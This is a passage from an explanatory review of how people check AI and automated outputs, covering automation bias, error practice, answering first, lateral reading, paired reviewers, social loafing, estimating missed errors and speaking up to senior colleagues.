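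Research by Tully, Longoni and Appel, as described by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. Such people might also be easily impressed by a famous developer, and a course that explained how AI works could help. But being keen to use AI isn't the same as accepting its errors, and Blanchard and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied the two together.

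None of these studies compared how accurately people with more and less AI knowledge estimate their own scores. A course could test this fairly easily by having people who had and hadn't taken it review 40 outputs and then estimate how many errors they had missed. Suppose those who took the course missed four errors on average but thought they had missed one, while the others missed five and thought they had missed four. The course would then have made people slightly better at reviewing but much worse at judging how well they had done.

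### Knowing the subject

Employers might instead rely on people who know the subject well. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online panel. After a short lesson on effective praise, everyone judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 judgements in each set.

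The table gives the results for the version in which people saw the AI's verdict without an explanation. The acceptance rates for right verdicts and the d′ values are calculated from the figures the researchers report.

| | Trained tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 79% | 87% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 66% | 76% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions overall | 70% | 74% |

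The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the panel did, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Their d′ was almost the same as the panel's, so they relied on the AI less but were no better at telling when it was wrong. Since the AI was usually right, they made fewer correct decisions overall. The tutors were also 17 years younger on average, so expertise may not explain the difference. Judging praise may also be an unusual task, because the tutors did no better than the panel at it even without AI. An accountant would have more of an advantage over a layperson when reviewing a tax return.

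### What courses may still be good for

The best defence of courses is that people need some knowledge before they can practise reviewing. Gaudreau, the man who asked Meta AI about a telephone number, would have had a reason to check the chatbot's answer if he had known that a company's chatbot doesn't necessarily draw on the company's records. Someone who doesn't know this might see no point in an exercise on finding errors, or might treat each error as a rare fault that the developer would soon fix.

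Most of these lessons were also very short, and we wouldn't expect anyone to learn a skill like auditing accounts in 15 minutes. Length is a less likely explanation for the results of the 20-hour course in Pakistan, but that trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't conclude that the course failed.

A course could also teach people more specifically where to look. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubts that arise from the answer itself, such as a contradiction, from doubts that arise because a type of content is known to be risky, such as citations, figures or the terms of a policy. People can learn the second kind before they see any answers, so it suits a course. But none of the studies in the review compared a risky type of content with a safer one, so we don't know whether people who learn a list of risky types check the right things.

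A researcher could test whether courses prepare people for practice by randomly assigning reviewers to a course, practice, both or neither, and then measuring how many right and wrong outputs they accept. If the course is a necessary first step, it may do little by itself, but people who take it before practising should improve more than people who only practise. They should also improve more than people who spend the course hours on extra practice, since otherwise an employer would do better to skip the course.

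## Does practice in finding errors work better?

A course on AI's mistakes may not require people to find any. In error practice, people review outputs that include real or planted errors, then learn which ones they caught. The best evidence that this helps comes from studies of automated aids in simulated control rooms, which psychologists ran long before chatbots became common.

### Seeing an automated aid fail

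Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with the help of an automated aid. When something broke, the aid diagnosed the fault, and trainees could check other readings before acting on the diagnosis. All of them were told that the aid might fail, and some also saw it make mistakes during training. Those who had seen mistakes later checked the aid more thoroughly. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to show reliably whether seeing mistakes in training made people less likely to follow a false diagnosis.

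Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students run the life-support system of an imaginary spacecraft. The students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, passed a test on another day, and heard a warning to cross-check every diagnosis from the automated aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so students who followed the bad advice would find out. The aid then gave each student either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

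Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. Both groups had heard the same warning, so the difference is the added effect of seeing a real failure. But the result is fragile, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the first group had made the error.

Among students in the longer session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. The gap lasted for the full two hours, even though trust in the aid partly recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the checks took, so the extra checking seems to have added little time. It is also a better sign than general suspicion would be, because the readings could confirm a diagnosis as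 well as refute it.

Checking didn't always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A reviewer can make the same mistake with a chatbot's sources by opening each link, seeing a page on the right topic and moving on.

### Practice on one kind of error

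People who practise on one kind of failure may not get better at catching another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) gave 23 students three 20-minute training units in the same spacecraft simulation, with feedback after each. During training, about half of the students had an aid that failed to raise the alarm for two of the 10 faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed two more faults and later gave one false diagnosis.

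| Error in the test | Had practised on missed alarms | Had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice made a large difference at the first missed alarm. By the second, the students who hadn't practiced had caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from one real failure. Practice lets people learn that lesson when a mistake does no harm.

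But the practice on missed alarms didn't protect students from the false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. By the same logic, a reviewer who practises on invented citations might not get better at noticing a wrong sum or an outdated rule.

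Manzey later reviewed this research with Raja Parasuraman in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and their conclusion sounds much gloomier. They write that people can't overcome complacency with simple practice, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The findings probably seem to conflict partly because "simple practice" means using the system more, which teaches people little if it seldom fails. The training in the experiments also reduced errors without preventing all of them, and two of Reichenbach and colleagues' 44 students still followed the wrong advice after seeing the aid fail.

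No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained people on seeded errors in a language model's output and then tested them on new outputs. The trials with doctors in Pakistan used seeded errors to test the reviewers, not to train them. Spacecraft faults also differ from chatbot errors, because the students had learned exactly which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis, while somebody reviewing a chatbot's report often has to work out what evidence would settle a claim and then find it.

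Until someone runs such a trial, a person who wants to practise has to rely partly on common sense. She could ask a colleague to take a few AI-written texts that the colleague has already verified, insert errors into some of them, and keep a list of the errors. These should be of several kinds, such as a wrong figure, a source that doesn't support the claim, and a missing condition. Some texts should contain no errors, so she can also count her false alarms. The colleague shouldn't tell her how many errors there are, or she might stop looking once she has found that many.

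Practice texts usually contain more errors than real ones, which could leave a reviewer too suspicious. Suppose a warning sign appears in 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers in a practice set are wrong, an answer with the sign has an 80% chance of being wrong. If only 5% of the answers the reviewer sees at work are wrong, the chance falls to 17%.

### Telling people where a system fails

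Telling people which mistakes a system tends to make would be quicker than letting them find out for themselves. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tried this with 225 people and three tasks. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a note whenever an item was of a kind the AI often got wrong. One note read, "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

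Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. For each person, it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. The table compares people who saw the notes with those who did not.

| Task | Difficult groups | Overall accuracy with notes | Accuracy on the difficult items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Very short reviews; reviews with many exclamation marks | Higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with AI alone | No significant difference |
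| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher than without AI, but not significantly higher than with AI alone | Higher than with AI alone for the woodpeckers |

The clearest success was with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart when they worked alone, did worse when they saw the AI's answers, and recovered when they read a note saying that the AI often confused the two. The note let them know when to use a skill they already had.

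For the hotel reviews, the notes didn't help on the difficult items, probably because people could hardly tell a fake review from a real one. Those without AI were right only 56% of the time. But there were only two possible answers, so people could have reversed the AI's answer on the kinds of review it usually got wrong. It was right on just one in five of the reviews with many exclamation marks and two in five of the very short ones. Someone who reversed its answers on both kinds and accepted the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. The AI got 22, and people who saw the notes averaged fewer than the AI.

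A note about an AI's weaknesses is most useful to someone who can find the right answer when the AI is wrong. With a chatbot, there are usually many possible answers, so knowing that one is probably wrong doesn't reveal which is right. To find out, the reviewer needs either the relevant skill or a good source.

It is also unclear whether people would learn from such notes. In the hotel task, people who saw them were at first about as accurate as those with AI alone, and improved by roughly 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews. But they saw the notes throughout, and Cabrera and colleagues didn't test them without the notes afterwards. The notes didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

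### Answering first

Practice sets take time to prepare, and a developer rarely publishes a list of its system's weaknesses. A person can also adopt habits that apply to any output, such as writing down her own answer before she sees the AI's (a form of cognitive forcing).

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several forcing steps in 2021. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which people had to predict the outcome before they saw the AI's output. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes another that let people choose whether to see the AI's suggestion at all. These steps reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note that people often found the most effective steps frustrating. A reviewer who chooses her own habits could easily drop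 the ones that would help her most.

Reviewers have a good reason to write their own answer before reading the AI's. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people write about a short story, sometimes with an AI's suggestions on the screen. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions were all accurate, so this experiment doesn't show whether people copied errors. It does suggest that reviewers who read the AI's answer before forming their own will partly repeat it.

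Writing down an answer in advance doesn't help much if the answer is a guess. Unsure students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered each question beforehand, but without feedback most of them still switched to the AI adviser's answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people recruited online. The model was wrong on about 31% of the test questions. People were right on fewer than three in ten of those (8.9% of all questions), so their own knowledge could not have corrected most of the model's errors.

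Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. On questions that the model got wrong, accuracy rose by only about five points, which wasn't significant. A reviewer's own answer is therefore most useful for showing her where to check. If it differs from the AI's, she shouldn't assume that hers is right.

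### Questioning the AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps that come after people have read the output. They had 214 people review five pieces of AI-assisted writing, each with the AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption in the AI's plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

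People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but no group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results don't show that it worked better than doing no exercise.

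A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. But its results reverse two patterns in the raw figures: the order of the four groups, and whether people were more accurate on sound drafts or flawed ones. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally counted incorrect judgments instead of correct ones, in which case the exercise on assumptions worked better than the control. This is only a guess, and until somebody resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

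The exercises didn't significantly increase people's overall mental workload. People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful for giving feedback, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of flawed drafts they accepted. So reviewers' own opinions don't reliably show which habits work.

### Leaving the page

Fact-checkers' habit of looking up what other sources say about a website applies more directly to reputation. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who study how people judge information online, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. Many historians and students stayed on the site and were swayed by features such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to look the site up elsewhere, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions and took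 much less time.

The fact-checkers differed from the others in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that lateral reading can be taught. Wineburg, McGrew and colleagues tested that in a 2022 study of 499 high school students. Teachers gave about half of them six 50-minute lessons, and those students improved more at judging online sources than similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning students at random, so other differences may have contributed. The lessons dealt with websites, not chatbots' answers.

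Lateral reading needs some adjustment for chatbots. A student who looks up an unfamiliar website wants to know whether its publisher is trustworthy. Someone who looks up a famous AI company will find plenty of evidence that it is competent, which could make her more willing to accept a wrong answer. She should look up the chatbot's claim instead, in a source that the chatbot didn't write and preferably didn't choose.

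People seem to value evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims, and put the documents behind each verdict in the same window. People said the documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. By contrast, most participants in the experiment with the invented chatbot Theta never clicked on a link to a source. But people's opinions about what was useful don't show how many errors they caught. The AI had based its verdicts on the same documents, so reading them could reveal that it had misread a document, but not that it had overlooked a better one.

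### Considering the opposite

Another habit is to ask whether you would judge a study the same way if it had found the opposite. People usually find more fault with a study when they dislike its result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way with the opposite result.

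The instruction to be fair, like a general warning that AI can make mistakes, gives people a goal but no method for reaching it. The more successful instruction gave people a specific comparison to make. A reviewer could adapt it to reputation by asking, "Would I accept this answer if it came from a company I had never heard of?" If she wouldn't, she should make the same checks she would make on that company's answer.

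Imagining that the answer came from an unknown company takes a few seconds and seems sensible, but it differs greatly from the original experiment. The people in that experiment had strong opinions and two studies to criticise, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no idea what could be wrong with the answer. She might decide that it still sounded fine and feel more confident than before.

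### A routine for a short briefing

These habits can be combined into a routine. Suppose that the manager of a bakery with six delivery vans asks a chatbot whether to replace them with electric ones, which she would keep for eight years. It writes this briefing:

> Electric vans cost $8,000 more than diesel vans but save 12 cents a mile. At 15,000 miles a year, each van would save $1,800, or $12,800 a year for all six. The state also pays a grant of $7,500 per van, so you would recover the extra cost within four months. Electric vans have been on sale in the state since 2011.

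Before she reads the chatbot's answer, she writes down what she expects. Her vans rarely leave town, so she guesses that electric ones would take about six years to pay for themselves. When she reads "four months", she knows either she or the chatbot is badly wrong.

She then lists the claims and estimates how much she would lose if each were false. For example, she considers what would happen if her vans covered only 9,000 miles a year. She starts with the claim that would cost her the most if it were false.

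| Claim | Possible loss over eight years | How she checks it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state pays $7,500 per van | $45,000 | The state energy office's website | The grant closed in June |
| Each van covers 15,000 miles a year | $34,560, if the true figure is 9,000 | The vans' service records | 9,000 miles |
| Electric vans save 12 cents a mile | $28,800, if the true figure is 8 cents | Fuel receipts and the electricity tariff | Correct |
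| Six vans would save $12,800 a year | $16,000 | Her own calculation | 6 × $1,800 = $10,800 |
| Electric vans cost $8,000 more | $12,000, if the true figure is $10,000 | Quotes from two dealers | Correct |
| They have been on sale since 2011 | Nothing | She doesn't | Unchecked |

The chatbot's link for the grant leads to a van dealer's page, which still advertises it. She learns that the grant has closed only because she goes on to check the state's own website.

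The wrong total is easy to miss because $12,800 looks plausible beside $1,800. Theta's users often accepted answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, so recalculating should be a separate step. She should also redo every figure that depends on a claim she has corrected. At 9,000 miles a year, each van would save $1,080 a year, or $8,640 over eight years, which barely covers the extra $8,000. The six vans would leave her about $83,000 better off if she corrected only the sum and kept the briefing's assumptions, but less than $4,000 better off after all her checks.

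Finally, she records what she checked, where she looked and what she found, including the claims that turned out to be correct. Writing down the figure from each source should make it harder to look at the source without taking it in, as some of the students in the spacecraft simulation apparently did. After 10 or 20 briefings, the record will also give her feedback that chatbot users usually lack, by showing which kinds of claim this chatbot tends to get wrong.

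| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Write down an expectation | Trials of cognitive forcing, mostly on simpler decisions |
| List the claims | Judgment |
| Rank them by the loss if they are wrong | Judgment, following the rule on when a check is worth its cost |
| Check the top ones against independent sources | A classroom study of lateral reading on websites |
| Recalculate the figures | Judgment |
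| Record the results | Judgment, supported by trials in which people needed feedback to adjust their reliance |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole routine. It might take the bakery manager 40 minutes, which is reasonable when tens of thousands of dollars are at stake but too long for a question about where to have lunch. It also can't find what the briefing leaves out. If electric vans needed a $20,000 charging station and the briefing omitted it, her list of claims wouldn't include it either. She is most likely to notice the omission if she also writes down, at the start, which costs she expects the briefing to cover.

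### Hiding and swapping the developer's name

A reviewer cannot tell from this practice whether she is more lenient with a famous developer. To test this, an organiser could prepare 40 short outputs, 20 of them with an error, and show her half under a famous developer's name and half under an unknown developer's, with 10 flawed outputs in each half. A second reviewer would see the same outputs with the names swapped, so that neither name was always attached to the harder ones. For each reviewer, the organiser would then compare the number of missed errors and the number of false alarms under the two names.

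In a simpler version, the organiser hides the names and compares the results with those from a similar set with names. This avoids false labels, although reviewers may try to guess. Warren and colleagues hid who had published the documents in their experiment, and participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. A chatbot's style or layout could also reveal its developer, so all the outputs should have the same format.

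One reviewer's results would be very uncertain. Suppose she misses six of the 10 errors under the famous name and three of the 10 under the unknown one. Even if the names had no effect on her, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. With 20 reviewers, there would be 200 flawed outputs under each name, and a gap of 10 percentage points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A single score can therefore give a reviewer something to think about, but she would need to repeat the exercise before drawing conclusions.

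A gap doesn't always mean deference either, since she may be giving sensible weight to a good developer's record. It would be more worrying if she opened fewer sources when an output carried the famous name, or became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The organiser should therefore record which sources she opens as well as what she decides.

No trial seems to have tested whether this exercise makes people less influenced by a developer's name. The closest is the interview experiment with Meta AI's name, but the researchers were measuring the effect of the description, not trying to reduce it. The exercise might also make reviewers too hard on famous developers, causing extra false alarms under those names. A good trial would compare the exercise with the same amount of ordinary error practice and test everyone again on new outputs a few weeks later. The later test is needed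 because people who have just learned that they favour a famous name will probably be careful for a few hours, and the experiments with automated aids followed people for only a couple of hours after they saw a failure.

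## How can a team keep its review independent?

An organisation can ask two people to review the same AI output, so that one catches what the other misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard calculation. If each reviewer finds 70% of the errors, working completely independently, the second finds 70% of what the first missed, and together they find 91%. But Cymek warns that people who share a checking task are rarely that independent.

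One reason two readers miss the same errors is that they may believe the same things. Imagine a report with 100 errors, 20 of them in a passage about the AI developer's own test results. Both readers admire the developer and skip that passage, and each finds 70 of the other 80 errors. Together they find only about 79. More readers with the same opinion wouldn't help much, because they would skip the passage too.

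Each reader may also leave the checking to the other, much as a hospital may assume that other hospitals have tested a product.

### Two people and one automated aid

Around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a simplified flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and which button to press. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the students knew that the gauges and map were always correct.

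In each pair, both students had to watch for events, but only one worked the controls. The other also solved multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either result. An experiment of this size could easily miss an improvement of less than one error, and a partner without the extra task might have helped more. But two independent observers should have followed about 1.5 fewer wrong instructions than one, a difference the experiment would probably have detected.

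What the students heard beforehand did make a difference.

| Instructions about the aid | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check it against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, because people rely on such aids too much and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who had heard about the two kinds of error followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups, but they missed about as many of the events that the aid didn't announce. Showing the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions had no detectable effect. Omissions from a chatbot's report may be as hard to notice as those unannounced events.

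Skitka also tested whether people ignore the gauges or look at them and believe the aid anyway. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. They read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. Most followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator probably hadn't looked at the gauges. A team could therefore put independent evidence beside the AI's claim and state how reliable each is, though comparing them is easier for people who have nothing else to do.

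Groups may rely on an AI more than individuals do. In 2023 Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had individuals and groups use an AI's predictions to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

### When the other reader seems reliable

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because it is shared. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team's performance to be assessed checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. Their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance each did about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures than individuals did.

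These partners worked at the same time. Office reviewers more often work one after the other, and the second may see the first one's comments. Cymek tested this arrangement in two experiments with simulated mammograms. When second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group loafed. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent less time searching, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people who worked alone.

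In an earlier experiment on chemical production, seeing a partner's decisions was more harmful. Second checkers who saw the decisions of a highly reliable partner checked much less and caught fewer defects. Hiding the first review therefore seems sensible when missed errors are serious, though it can also lead to more false alarms.

Cymek describes two other experiments relevant to reputation. In one, people reviewed a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been very reliable, but not if the first reviewer had been less reliable. In the other, people inspected materials for cracks and similar flaws. Those who were told that the first inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who weren't. Everyone could see that the first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, and Cymek suggests that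 seeing this mattered more than the description. A team that regularly sees an AI's errors might likewise pay less attention to the developer's reputation.

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. About half saw boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot was right about every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone.

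Both groups of students uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards and took their time, so the group with the robot probably looked less attentively. Some trainees in the spacecraft simulation similarly opened the right readings without taking them in. A team can therefore use a log of the sources a reviewer opened to prove that she skipped a check, but not that she did it properly.

### Who has to answer for the review?

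Making people accountable should help if they check less when nobody can tell who did what, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

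The researchers made that second comparison after the experiment, and a careful pilot may both feel accountable and check more. But in a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because airline pilots already feel responsible for their flights, so an experimenter can't add much to that feeling, while students in a laboratory have less reason to care.

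If a manager holds reviewers accountable only for how many reports they approve, the easiest way for them to do well is to approve reports unread. The manager could instead put each reviewer's name beside the claims that person checked, have someone else recheck a few of them, and tell the reviewer what the recheck found. This would give reviewers the individual feedback that prevented loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. The rechecks would also need to include rejected claims, because otherwise reviewers could protect themselves by rejecting too much.

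### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers' notes can also give a rough idea of how many errors both of them missed. Say reviewer A finds 12 errors in a long report, reviewer B finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. B has found half of the errors on A's list. If she is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, she has found about half of all the errors, and her 10 imply a total of 20:

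estimated total = A's errors × B's errors ÷ errors on both lists = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next.

The estimate is rough with numbers this small. If only five errors were on both lists, the estimated total would be 24, with seven still to find. If seven were on both lists, the total would be about 17, with two to find. The reviewers also have to work separately, and someone has to confirm that everything on the lists is an error.

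Shared trust in the developer makes the estimate too low. The two readers who skipped the passage about the developer's tests each found 70 errors, and about 61 would be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 70 × 70 ÷ 61, or about 80, so they would conclude that they had missed only one error. They had actually missed 21, because the formula doesn't account for errors that neither reader had any chance of finding.

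The problem is similar but smaller if trust only makes both readers less careful. They will tend to find the same obvious errors and miss the same plausible ones, so their lists will overlap more than independent readers' lists would. A and B's estimate of four remaining errors is then probably too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly checks the figures and B mostly checks the sources, their lists will hardly overlap, even if they have found nearly everything between them. The formula works best when both reviewers try to check everything but don't share assumptions. For example, the organiser could hide the developer's name from both reviewers and choose one who rarely uses AI. A low estimate still wouldn't prove that the report was nearly free of errors, since both reviewers might miss the same ones for some other reason.

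### Challenging a senior colleague

Finding an error helps the team only if the person who finds it speaks up. A junior analyst who doubts an AI's forecast may say nothing because they assume the director who sent it round has checked it, or because they don't want to embarrass the director.

Airlines have faced a version of this problem. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing gear fault, until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators found that the captain hadn't responded properly to the low fuel or to his crew's warnings about it, and that the other two crew members hadn't made their concern clear enough. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major accidents involving crew errors. In 31 of them, someone had failed to monitor or challenge another crew member's mistake.

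Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that crew resource management, a kind of team training, began as a response to accidents in which the crew was at fault. It teaches crews to use everyone's knowledge and pilots to ask for their colleagues' opinions. Johnson reports in *Human Error and Group Work* that captains whose crews made fewer errors stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. This is only a correlation, but stating a plan gives the rest of the crew something to check.

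Some airlines also teach a two-challenge rule. If a pilot questions a dangerous action twice and gets no adequate response, she takes over the controls. The rule makes it easier to speak up because it turns a personal criticism into a normal procedure.

In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of aviation crew training. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it made flying safer. Serious accidents are so rare that an airline would need many years of data to see a difference, and its aircraft and procedures would change in that time. Hospitals have since adopted similar training. In a 2009 study, trainee anaesthetists who learned the two-challenge rule challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in simulated operations. The researchers compared the same trainees before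 and after the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

An office can't use the rule in the same form, because a junior analyst has no controls to take over. But it could let anyone hold back a document by asking for the evidence behind a particular claim. If the author doesn't provide evidence after two requests, the question would go to a named third person. The request should be for a source the AI didn't write. Otherwise the director could answer that the system comes from the best company in the field, which wouldn't show whether the forecast was right.

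### Assigned and sincere dissent

When everyone on a team agrees, there is no dissenter to protect. Some teams then appoint a devil's advocate, who has to argue against the majority whatever she thinks.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in experiments published in 2001. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions to a problem, and more original ones, than people who faced a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate could also lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Nemeth thinks people take an objection more seriously when they know the speaker means it and is risking the group's disapproval.

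A manager can't order somebody to disagree sincerely, but she can find people who already do, perhaps by asking everybody to write down their doubts before the discussion starts or by inviting a colleague who has had bad experiences with the system. The experiments measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not how many errors they caught. A devil's advocate might therefore still be useful for finding factual mistakes, since a figure can be checked even if the person who questions it was told to object.

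In 2024, Chiang and colleagues used a language model as a devil's advocate in group decisions. They tested versions that argued against either an AI system's recommendation or the majority opinion in the group, and some versions could also reply to the group's arguments. The versions that argued against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI system appropriately. Groups generally didn't feel they were working much harder with the language model involved.

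An AI assigned to dissent doesn't get tired or worry about its career, but it argues against right answers as well as wrong ones. If it comes from the same developer as the system under review, it may share that system's errors. A group that gives in to the dissenter because a famous company built it has only moved its deference from one AI to another. The dissenter is most useful when it points to evidence that people can check themselves.

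### Errors that hardly ever occur

People tend to miss things they rarely find. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect among radiologists in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

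Part of the reason seems to be that people who rarely find anything want stronger evidence before they report it. In signal detection terms, their criterion shifts more than their ability to discriminate does. They also tend to stop searching sooner.

This could become a bigger problem as AI systems improve. Suppose the mammogram figures applied to a chatbot. If 500 of its 1,000 answers were wrong, a reviewer would miss 60 of the errors. If only 10 were wrong, she would miss three. The better chatbot would still leave far fewer errors in the final work, but each error it did make would be two and a half times as likely to get past her. Knowing that a respected company built the system might have a similar effect, because the reviewer may expect errors to be rare before she has seen any of its answers.

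Practice can partly correct the tendency to miss rare errors. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback. A reviewer who expects few errors in a long session could therefore start with a few practice texts that contain many known errors.

### Planting errors in live work

An organiser can also plant errors in the real work. Cymek describes how airport scanners add fake images of weapons to pictures of real bags, so that screeners find threats more often. This also lets the airport keep measuring how many threats its screeners catch. Real weapons are so rare, though, that it's hard to tell whether screeners catch more of them as a result.

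The organiser could add a few wrong figures or unsupported claims to AI drafts each week, without telling reviewers which drafts. The share of these planted errors that reviewers catch can be used to estimate how many real errors they miss. If they find 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and also find 35 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which they missed about 15. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so monthly comparisons between individual reviewers would mostly reflect chance.

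The calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Catching an obvious spelling mistake is little evidence that reviewers would notice a false claim about a court case. The organiser should also put some errors in the parts that people are most likely to trust. Reviewers who skip the passage about the developer's tests, for example, will miss every error planted there, which reveals a gap that comparing two reviewers' lists can't detect.

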